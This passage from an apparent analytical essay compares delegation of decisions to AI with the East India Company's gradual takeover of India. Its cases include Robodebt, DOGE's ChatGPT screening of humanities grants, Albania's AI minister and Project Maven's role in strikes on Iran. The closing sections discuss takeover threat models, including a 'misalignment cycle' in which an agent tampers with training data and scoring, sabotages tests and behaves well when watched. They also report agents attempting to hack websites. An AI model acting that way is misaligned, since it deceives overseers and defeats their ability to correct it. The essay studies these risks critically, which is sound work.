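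She received a letter asking her to explain the discrepancy. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the system used the average and raised a debt. Previously, officers had been able to get the figures from employers. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice Robodebt made the recipient disprove it. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 of these letters a week.

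The head of the department kept nominal authority because Australian social security law treats a computer program's decision as the department head's own. Recipients could appeal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged the ruling nor changed its practice, and other recipients could not cite it because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The tribunal could therefore overrule the system in individual cases, but the department kept sending letters to other recipients.

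The government conceded a case in the Federal Court in November 2019, and it was able to stop the scheme once it chose to. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. A royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In this case, one delegation did lead to the next. Years of data-matching had produced a list of suspicious cases far too long for officers to work through, and automating their part was the obvious solution.

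### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending. The political scientist Allison Stanger has compared it with the East India Company. DOGE staff used AI on contracts, rules and grants. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs had marked about 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation, based on only the opening pages of each. According to Sanders and Schneier, DOGE also planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

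The grants are the best documented of the three because the recipients sued. In early April 2025 more than 1,400 recipients learned that the government had terminated their NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total. NEH proposals normally pass through peer review, staff recommendations and a council of 26 private citizens before the chair decides. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two DOGE employees in their twenties with no experience of administering grants, were responsible for the terminations.

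NEH staff had already rated each grant "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable" for its connection to themes that the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. They sent their spreadsheet to DOGE on 13 March. Fox then pasted short descriptions of the grants that staff had marked "not applicable" into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

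ChatGPT answered yes in two cases where a reviewer who opened the files would have caught the mistake. One was a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities over their building codes. The other was a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, for which ChatGPT answered yes because the writings would shed light on Jewish thought.

How far this was delegation to AI is debatable. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", and a colleague testified that DOGE soon widened its targets to anything that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. If DOGE meant to end most of the grants anyway, people had already made the decision and ChatGPT was supplying reasons for it. According to devtake's *A judge killed DOGE's grant purge*, the government nonetheless argued in court that ChatGPT, not the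 government, had made the classifications. The judge, Colleen McMahon, rejected this defence. She was right to, since Fox wrote the question, chose which grants to ask about and could have ignored any answer.

AI still changed who could do the job. Two people with a keyword list and a chatbot went through an agency's entire recent portfolio in about three weeks, without needing help from anyone who knew the subject. People, rather than AI, displaced the NEH's leaders and experts. McDonald kept his title, but according to Just Security's *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), which reproduces the plaintiffs' complaint, he told staff the day after the terminations that DOGE had written the letters and that he did not know how many grants it had ended. LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* adds that DOGE overrode recommendations from the agency's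 leaders, who by law had more say over the grants than DOGE did. The agency's spreadsheet had also made the next step easier, because Fox and Cavanaugh started from it.

McMahon first ruled against DOGE in July 2025, when she suspended the terminations for members of the Authors Guild, a writers' association that had sued, until the case was decided. In her final ruling on 7 May 2026, she declared the terminations unlawful, and ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reported that she had blocked the government from carrying them out. The order requires the government to withdraw its termination letters but not to pay the money immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. Scholars who had taken unpaid leave because they were counting on a grant may therefore still have to wait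 for the money.

DOGE ended before the lawsuit did. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, told Reuters that it no longer existed as a centralised body. It left little working automation behind. By that September, Sanders and Schneier had found few successful examples and little savings. They blame the aims of the people in charge and think a different administration could use the same technology well, for translation or for clearing the immigration courts' backlog. The NEH case supports their view that those aims were to blame, and it also shows that the technology does little to restrain the people using it.

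### Albania's AI minister

The argument that AI would reduce bribery is strongest for public tenders, because officials who cannot choose the winner cannot take bribes for choosing it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, the e-Albania AI assistant, as minister for public procurement. He was unusually frank about the gradual handover. According to Digital Times Nigeria, he said that decisions on tenders would move "step-by-step" from the ministries to the AI, until tenders were "100 per cent incorruptible".

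The presidential decree on the new cabinet, however, did not list Diella as a member, and made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), which found no evidence that the system had any real part in decisions. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that it was still a chatbot five months later. Human officials continued to sign the awards. Diella has made no decisions to overrule, and Albania's arrangement is the reverse of Bengal's, since the AI holds the title while the prime minister and his officials keep the power.

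This makes claims about its success hard to credit. Analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December that the AI minister had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, according to Alfapress' *New York Times*, an Albanian summary of an American report. Rama has better numbers, but they cover a period almost entirely before Diella existed. Tenders without competition fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, he said in a speech reproduced in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

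Prosecutors have accused the heads of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. None of the accused had been indicted by August 2026, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Tirana Times reported that prosecutors also say the suspects used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. An AI system that scored every bid impartially would not have prevented this intimidation, since it can only compare the bids that remain. It might still help prevent ordinary favouritism, such as an official marking down the better offer.

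Rama returned to the subject on 17 November 2026, when the government presented a new system of centralised purchasing. He said work on the electronic platform was only now ready to begin. Diella would gather each company's records from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to collect certificates, a real saving for a small firm. It would also oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. In its summary, the government promises that decision-making "will remain human". But in the same month, 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026) reported that he aimed for a procurement process run entirely through AI.

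So far, Albania has given AI assistants titles faster than it has given them powers. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that Rama has announced a second assistant, called Gjoni, and McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes the government's plan for 83 more, for individual members of parliament, by the end of 2026. The purchasing platform would be the first of these steps to affect decisions about public money. If Diella helps write the specification, set the ceiling and rank the bids, the official who signs the award will need an independent way to check the ranking, and the government has not yet explained what that would be.

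## How far have armed forces handed decisions to AI?

An officer who approves an air strike can seldom inspect the target, and nobody can appeal the decision after the strike. The officer relies on analysts, databases and, increasingly, software. The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The fullest public account of how it works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The paper draws on unpublished documents from the main contractor, Palantir, and on a recent book about the project by the journalist Katrina Manson.

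### From labelling video to planning strikes

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Maven was first used to mark vehicles, people and possible hideouts in drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. Google worked on Maven early but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over.

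Analysts still had to check Maven's labels, which were often wrong. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are at least two years old, which is a long time in computer vision. The United States still used Maven in combat. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said computer vision had helped to identify them. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes.

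The next problem was scattered information. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Some carried printouts between terminals. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, put drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. By 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources. People still judged what the combined information meant. Seeing the sources together should make contradictions easier to spot, as long as someone has connected the relevant ones.

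Once staff had found a target, they also had to work out how to hit it, moving the details by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven now proposes the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to reach the target. The user picks one from the ranked list, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the platform. Having software rank the options matters less here than it would in choosing what to bomb, although the choice of weapon affects how many bystanders are at risk.

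The Scarlet Dragon exercises, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, suggest how much labour can be saved. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the one in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. But this compares an exercise with a real war, and it doesn't show that 20 people know as much about each target as 2,000 did. Some of those 2,000 were also presumably in a position to notice when something was wrong.

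Language models arrived in late 2024, when Palantir brought Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks. Maven was now producing thousands of detections that somebody had to interpret, a problem that the earlier steps had partly created and that the language models addressed. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that the models could find patterns in those detections over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and develop courses of action. An anonymous official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

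Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. These descriptions could both be accurate if a suggestion becomes a target only when an officer accepts it, in which case how much has been delegated depends on how the officer decides.

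On 9 March 2026, nine days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that Maven would become a program of record, meaning an approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Feinberg wanted "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces, and he pushed every service to adopt Maven by September. Officers could still reject targets. But this administrative change let the services count on Maven lasting and plan their staffing and training around it, which may do more to entrench the handover of decisions to AI than any of the technical steps.

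### What the figures from Iran measure

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. By the White House's count of 8 April, they had struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the opening day's total. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with supporting strikes across the whole campaign, and that a spokesperson said classified use of the platform rose 89 per cent from one month to the next.

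These numbers measure the pace of the bombing, but they don't show what share of the targets Maven proposed, or how many of its proposals the staff would have chosen anyway. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials say that the United States had spent decades compiling a list of fixed sites in Iran, which military lawyers scrutinise, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives AI a much larger role, reporting that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That would not prove AI chose them, because a system can suggest a building that a person put on the list years earlier.

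The speed also protects American crews. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force officer Patricia Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. A commander who turned Maven down would have to justify the longer wait to those crews.

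### Is human approval a formality?

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, according to Defense One (2026). A specialist matches the target with available munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, and planners turn the list of targets into a war plan and then into orders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says AI helps to do hours or days of this work in seconds, so that commanders can decide faster than the enemy can react. Stanley says "you always have the human who will analyze the situation".

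Critics mostly accept that a person gives the approval, but they worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned that approval could become a "mere formality". Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Commanders are describing who has the authority to approve a strike, while critics are asking whether that authority has become nominal, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions.

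*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, explains that official rules in several Western militaries require an "appropriate" or "context-dependent" degree of human involvement. An officer could plausibly meet that standard after two minutes with the file or after two days. RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

The Pentagon has not published how much time people spent on each target, which would help to settle the dispute. Public statements describe only how fast the software works. The time available depends heavily on staffing. With 1,000 targets in a day, a cell with 20 people on duty around the clock would have about 29 minutes of staff time for each, while a cell of 2,000 would have 48 hours. Central Command presumably had far more than 20 people on the job, and staff had examined many of the fixed sites in earlier years. The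 total time spent on each target could therefore have been generous, although a careful review in 2012 is of little use if the building has changed since.

It would also help to know how often officers rejected Maven's recommendations and why, but that is not public either. A low rejection rate alone would prove little, as in Poland's job centres. The test that Pistillo and colleagues proposed for AI companies would reveal more. At an exercise like Scarlet Dragon, the Pentagon could plant mistakes, such as a hospital still labelled as a military site, and publish the result without revealing anything about real targets.

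Some error rates are public, but they don't measure how often forces choose the wrong target. The 60 per cent figure is for recognising objects in images, and an analyst can correctly recognise a building without knowing who is inside it. For the Iran war, the main evidence is Cooper's testimony to a House committee in May. He said that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 incidents described in a *New York Times* article, and that only one, at a school in Minab, matched an American strike. A weekend's check by the force whose conduct is in question is thin evidence, and it gives no error rate for the 13,000 targets.

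### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, according to Airwars (2026), which identified the dead by name. Early Iranian counts put the total at 168, but a local prosecutor later revised it to 156. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Of the countries fighting, only the United States has Tomahawks.

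President Trump has denied American responsibility, but an official told NPR that a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. By late October the Pentagon had not published its full investigation or said when it would, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The public therefore knows about the investigation only from people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

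Reports on the U.S. strike on a school in Iran describe a failure to update records. The school building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still showed a military site. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that intelligence officers are expected to verify old data with newer imagery. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the systems involved did not communicate, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that The Decoder summarises.

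CNN reported in July that senior officials had also received a more general warning, in messages saying that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. The targets still went onto the strike list.

Military targeting errors can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military and intelligence databases did not have its current address.

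Early reporting attributed the Minab error to people alone. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Former officers told Albergotti that the base would have been on the long-standing list of fixed targets, and that people would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They said the common practice was to ask for a computer-vision check only if someone noticed something odd. Albergotti argues that more AI might have saved the school, because an internet search would have found it. That is a fair point about what AI could do, but the Pentagon already had a powerful AI system, which evidently did not prevent the strike.

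Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, gave the software a larger role. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarises the investigation's findings as a combination of outdated data, satellite images and Maven. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that the site was among those Maven had recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts, and Air Force Times reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one.

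According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven turned a wrong record into a recommendation that people then trusted. If they are right, AI did play a role, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it. There is no public evidence that an AI system itself misidentified a school as a base. Nor has anyone established that Maven was necessary for the strike to happen, since the old record and the missing specialists might have been enough. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with that, because the complaint is about how the person decided.

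Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures, so focusing on isolated AI mistakes is too narrow. This seems the most useful way to think about Minab. An outdated database entry does no harm until somebody acts on it, and a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day will act on many more entries than one that can strike 100. To keep the number of mistakes from rising, it would have to check each entry more reliably, but the Pentagon cut the staff who did some of that checking.

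### An opponent who also automates

Any armed force can make Cooper's argument about deciding faster than the enemy can react. Militaries in China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain are also using AI in targeting, according to RUSI, and Israel has done so for years. Suppose two armies are hunting each other's mobile missile launchers, which can leave a firing position within minutes. An army that insists on an hour's review before each strike will keep hitting positions the launchers have already left, while its own launchers are destroyed. Its commanders might give up the longer review even if they would prefer to keep it.

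The Iran war is weak evidence for this pressure, because the United States automated even though it had most of the advantage in speed. Ukraine is a better test. Its drone makers told Air Force Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator, even in a war for national survival. The reason is partly technical. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He also said he supports "using the human element less and less". If the software gets better at detecting camouflaged targets, one of the main reasons for keeping the operator will disappear.

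A treaty could in principle relieve the pressure by letting both sides slow down. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why compliance would be hard to verify. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from an identical-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. There is no comparable measurement for AI systems. An inspector who watched an officer approve a target could not tell whether the officer had read the file, so each side would have reason to suspect the other of cheating.

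Awadh's rulers hired the East India Company's troops under similar pressure from their neighbours, and their own army declined. The Pentagon's equivalent of that army is the staff who can build a target list without Maven and recognise a bad one. If a cell of 20 can replace one of 2,000, the Pentagon will have little reason to train the other 1,980, and rebuilding that staff would take years.

The comparison is weaker on command. The Company commanded Awadh's hired regiments, whereas American officers control Maven and can ignore any of its recommendations. Nothing in the public record suggests that Maven has pursued aims of its own. The Pentagon does depend on companies it does not control. After a contract dispute, it ordered Claude's removal, and its research chief, Emil Michael, admitted that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor". But it could look for another supplier, a choice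 Saadat Ali did not have in 1801.

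## Does the comparison need someone who intends the takeover?

Project Maven took on one part of targeting after another, and nobody involved had to want American officers to lose control of targeting. The East India Company's expansion looks different because it is easy to picture Clive or Wellesley planning the next demand. *The Art of Commitment* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes how such an adversary works. Diplomats call the method salami tactics because the adversary takes a small slice at a time.

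Schelling thought a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If his parents allow that, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about, a little deeper each time, and soon his parents are shouting at him to stay where they can see him.

The child wins because the rule has no exact limit. Schelling argued that most commitments are like this, since nobody can define them in every detail and enforcing them is burdensome. No government goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An adversary who can guess when the other side would start to resist will keep each demand just short of that point. He can call the trespass an accident if someone objects, or use it as a precedent for asking for more if nobody does.

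Someone who intends a takeover can choose when to act, as Wellesley did when he used the fear of an Afghan invasion against Awadh. He can adapt to resistance, as the Company did by replacing Nawabs who gave it trouble. He can also conceal how much power he has taken, as the Company did by leaving a Nawab on the throne. A process that nobody directs has these advantages only by luck.

The tactics can fail. Schelling's example is the Soviet build-up in Cuba, which went well until the United States decided in 1962 to tolerate no more of it. Since a defender cannot punish every small trespass, he suggested that a reputation for occasionally overreacting might help.

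Scholars of international politics use the term "salami tactics" more strictly. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines it as repeated, limited faits accomplis, in which a state takes something first and leaves others to accept the loss. Much of India's colonial history does not fit this definition. Awadh's rulers, for example, signed treaties accepting East India Company troops. Delegation to AI fits even less well, because the people losing control usually buy the system themselves.

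### Did the Company mean to conquer India?

In 1883 the Cambridge historian J. R. Seeley wrote in *The Expansion of England* that the British seemed to have "conquered and peopled half the world in a fit of absence of mind". He was partly scolding his countrymen for taking so little interest in their empire, but he did consider the conquest of India the least intended of all the great things the English had done. He argued that the East India Company could win the country without great effort from Britain because most of its soldiers were Indian and Indians did not yet think of themselves as one nation.

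Seeley's critics can name people who did plan a takeover. In 1687 the Company's directors wrote of laying "the foundation of a large, well-grounded, sure English dominion in India". The Company was then at war with the Mughal empire. It lost and had to ask the emperor's pardon. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company behaved as a government from the seventeenth century, long before Plassey. In 1759, six years before the diwani, Clive wrote to William Pitt suggesting that the Crown take over Bengal because it might be too large for a trading company to rule, but Pitt did not pursue the idea.

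The directors had wanted an empire when they could not get one, but they often tried to stop their agents from acquiring one later. In the late 1760s they told their officials that Bengal, Bihar and Orissa were as far as they wished to go on that side of India. Clive agreed and called going further absurd. In 1784 Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Wellesley fought two large wars there anyway, and the directors, alarmed by the debts, were glad to see him replaced in 1805. In 1843 they condemned the annexation of Sindh, in what is now Pakistan, and the following year they recalled the Governor-General responsible. The Company still kept Sindh and most of the territory Wellesley had taken.

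Distance explains part of this. A letter from London took about six months to arrive, so a governor could start and finish a war before the directors had heard of it. Money probably explains more. Company officials made fortunes whenever they installed a new Nawab, and a larger army needed more revenue, which the next province could supply. Directors who disapproved of a conquest rarely wanted to give up the revenue from it. The historian P. J. Marshall looked for the causes of expansion more among the Company's men in India than in any plan made in London.

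Seeley was about half right. Nobody held to a single plan for the subcontinent from 1717 to 1856, but nearly every step had someone who intended it and someone who profited. Schelling's child can also end up swimming out of sight without having decided to, as long as he always wants to go a little deeper. So the comparison does not need a master plan for AI. It would be weaker if nobody wanted the individual steps, or if people could easily take back the decisions they had handed over.

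### A company as the encroacher

Allison Stanger and the historian William Dalrymple both compare today's technology companies to the East India Company. In "The AI Raj", a 2025 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* excerpted at length on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Stanger argues that AI companies are taking on public functions through their technical skill, much as the Company turned a licence to trade into the right to mint coins and collect taxes. In her account, each gain in efficiency justifies the next transfer of authority.

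Stanger's main evidence in *Efficiency − or empire?* is DOGE. It first asked for access to federal payment systems to find waste, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter government databases. Elon Musk, who led it, also controlled companies that federal agencies regulated, including the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI. Stanger writes that each step "might appear justified in isolation", which is close to the definition of incremental encroachment. But she also sees a coordinated strategy to put America's money in private hands, and her evidence for so large a plan is thin. She relies largely on the coincidence that President Trump has his own cryptocurrency and DOGE was apparently aligned with another, Dogecoin.

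DOGE is a poor example of a company taking over a state, because its power came from the president. It had no army or independent revenue, and it lasted less than a year. What its staff learned may outlast it, since Stanger points out that anyone who could read personal data could also copy it, and closing the office would not delete any copies.

Her history also makes the Company's rise look smoother than it was. She says few contemporaries noticed sovereignty shifting, but the governor of Bengal objected to the grant of 1717 as soon as it arrived. In The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, another extract from the essay, she claims the charter of 1600 allowed trading posts, negotiation and the defence of commercial interests, "Nothing more". In *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo*, the Italian version of a *New York Times* essay from August, Dalrymple (2026) says the charter authorised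 colonies and military operations from the start. Stanger is closer to right about 1600, but in 1661 Charles II explicitly allowed the Company to make war on non-Christian rulers. Either way, the British state had given the Company permission to fight a century before the Company ruled Bengal.

Dalrymple's argument rests more on the companies' size than on a hidden plan. He compares the value of the chip maker Nvidia, over $5 trillion, with Germany's annual output. The comparison is weak because a company's market value is a price for all its future profits, while GDP measures one year's output. His figures on bottlenecks are better. SpaceX's share of satellites launched rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to about 75 per cent last year, and the East India Company carried a similar share of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in 1820. He concedes that technology companies have no standing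 armies or territory, although they are working ever more closely with armed forces. According to Common Dreams' report on his essay, the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit in June 2025.

He is most persuasive on how a state comes to depend on a company. About 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned East India Company stock. When the Company ran out of money in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and then passed the Tea Act, which let it ship its unsold tea directly to America. Colonists threw the tea into Boston harbour, and within three years Britain was losing thirteen colonies. *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) quotes Dalrymple as writing that the government "set out to keep a company solvent". Neither the directors nor the ministers intended the most damaging episode in his version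 of the comparison.

Dalrymple's conclusion is hopeful because Parliament eventually subdued the Company. It put the Company's Governor-General, Warren Hastings, on trial in 1788. The Lords acquitted him, but later laws ended the Company's trading monopoly, and after the uprising of 1857 the Crown took over its territory and army. "States can master corporations", he writes, and they still have the means to do so, though today's governments lack the nerve to use them.

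The Crown took over 85 years after the bailout, and only after a rebellion. The bigger difficulty is that the people of Bengal and Awadh, not Parliament, had lost power. They couldn't vote for Parliament, and in 1858 they got a new ruler instead of their old powers. Citizens of a democracy are much better placed, since they can elect the government that regulates the companies. But a government could also take control of an AI company to use the company's systems itself, and its citizens might then be no better off than the people of Bengal were in 1858.

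Recent evidence on whether governments will be firm with AI companies is mixed. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, notes that two federal judges found Google to be an illegal monopolist, but neither broke it up. But the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal after its contract dispute with Anthropic, which suggests that a government can be firm with an AI company when it thinks its own authority is at stake.

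Some scholars think we should look at the owners rather than the companies. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) examines the ambitions of billionaires such as Musk and Peter Thiel, which extend to charter cities and new kinds of state. These men plainly have intentions, but neither their ambitions nor a company's can explain the clearest handover so far, which is happening inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies themselves are being displaced there, because their own researchers are handing decisions to AI.

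### A misaligned AI as the encroacher

If an AI company is losing control of its own research, the encroacher could be the AI. Pistillo and colleagues describe how this might happen in what they call a misalignment cycle. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to give a model the goals they intend, so an agent working on the next model could have an unintended goal that nobody has noticed. It could tamper with the training data, or with the system that scores the new model's answers, so that the new model shares the goal. It could then sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The new model would be more capable, be given more of the research, and repeat the process on its successor.

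This agent would closely resemble Schelling's adversary. It would keep each act too small to attract attention and behave well while being watched. Its employers would help by extending its duties after every success.

Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence for several parts of the cycle. Models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour in response. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. This year, agents that companies were using internally have tried to hack government websites and other firms. These findings make the cycle more plausible, but none involves an agent passing a hidden goal to its successor.

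The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues assessed the component abilities separately. It rated strategic deception, for which it had the most evidence, "weakly plausible". It gave the same rating to reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of success. It rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. It rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, "weakly implausible". That would be a serious problem for the misalignment cycle, since an agent has to know when it is being watched. But the rating depends on how strictly the studies are scored, and the review covers systems only up to mid-2025. Pistillo and colleagues are probably right about current models on this point.

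Uuk and colleagues warn that striking results are more likely to get noticed, so the studies they reviewed may lean towards alarming findings. They also did not model how the abilities would work together, as the cycle requires. An agent that can deceive in one experiment and tamper with its reward in another may still be unable to pursue a single aim through several generations of models.

Pistillo and colleagues' argument also runs into difficulty with its own premise, that nobody knows how to give a model the goals they want. A misaligned agent would have the same problem with its successor. If it failed, the successor might be misaligned in a different way, and the result would be a series of systems with assorted goals rather than one continuing adversary with a plan. A sufficiently capable agent might solve the problem, or might avoid it by copying its own training closely enough. A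 series of differently misaligned systems would still be worrying for the people supervising them, but it would resemble the East India Company less closely.

Even a powerful AI with its own aims would not necessarily take everything from people. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways people could be disempowered. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build decent lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The Nawab of Bengal in 1772 was disenfranchised in roughly this sense. Many of his subjects had suffered much worse in the recent famine, which killed perhaps a fifth of the population and which Dalrymple attributes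 partly to Company negligence.

Bales, a philosopher, uses the distinction to find a gap in a common argument. AI systems with many different goals might all seek power, because money and resources help with almost anything. But this is power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing any. A scientist who cures a disease becomes more powerful, and so do the patients. To show that people would lose out, one has to show that the AI would control them or take resources they need.

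An AI might want to control people for their labour, or to prevent them from interfering. Bales points out that these motives only make sense for an AI within a certain range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI could not control people, and a very strong one would have little use for their work and little to fear from them. Even within this range, force might be a bad choice, because people could retaliate, possibly with other AI systems on their side. The AI might do better to pay them.

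The Indian evidence makes this less reassuring. The Company paid for much of what it wanted, and its agreements with Awadh left the Nawab poorer and more dependent until Wellesley could threaten him with little effort. Bales accepts that economic relationships can be a means of control. His argument still shows that an AI adversary could make fair offers for a long time, and that people would have no obvious reason to treat it as an adversary during that time.

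### Competition without an encroacher

In a footnote, Bales mentions that many AI systems with narrow goals could together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but leaves the matter for another paper. The following year, Kulveit and colleagues argued that a similar process could happen without anyone planning it, because competition favours whoever delegates more.

The pressure to delegate comes from the time spent waiting for people. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. Without those waits, the same session would take a fifth of the time. The figure overstates how long human decisions take, since the person is presumably away for some of the wait. But the remaining human steps take up a larger share of the total as everything else speeds up. If a job takes ten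 hours of work plus two hours of review, the review is a sixth of the total. Once agents do the work in one hour, the review is two thirds, and a manager looking for savings will consider cutting it first.

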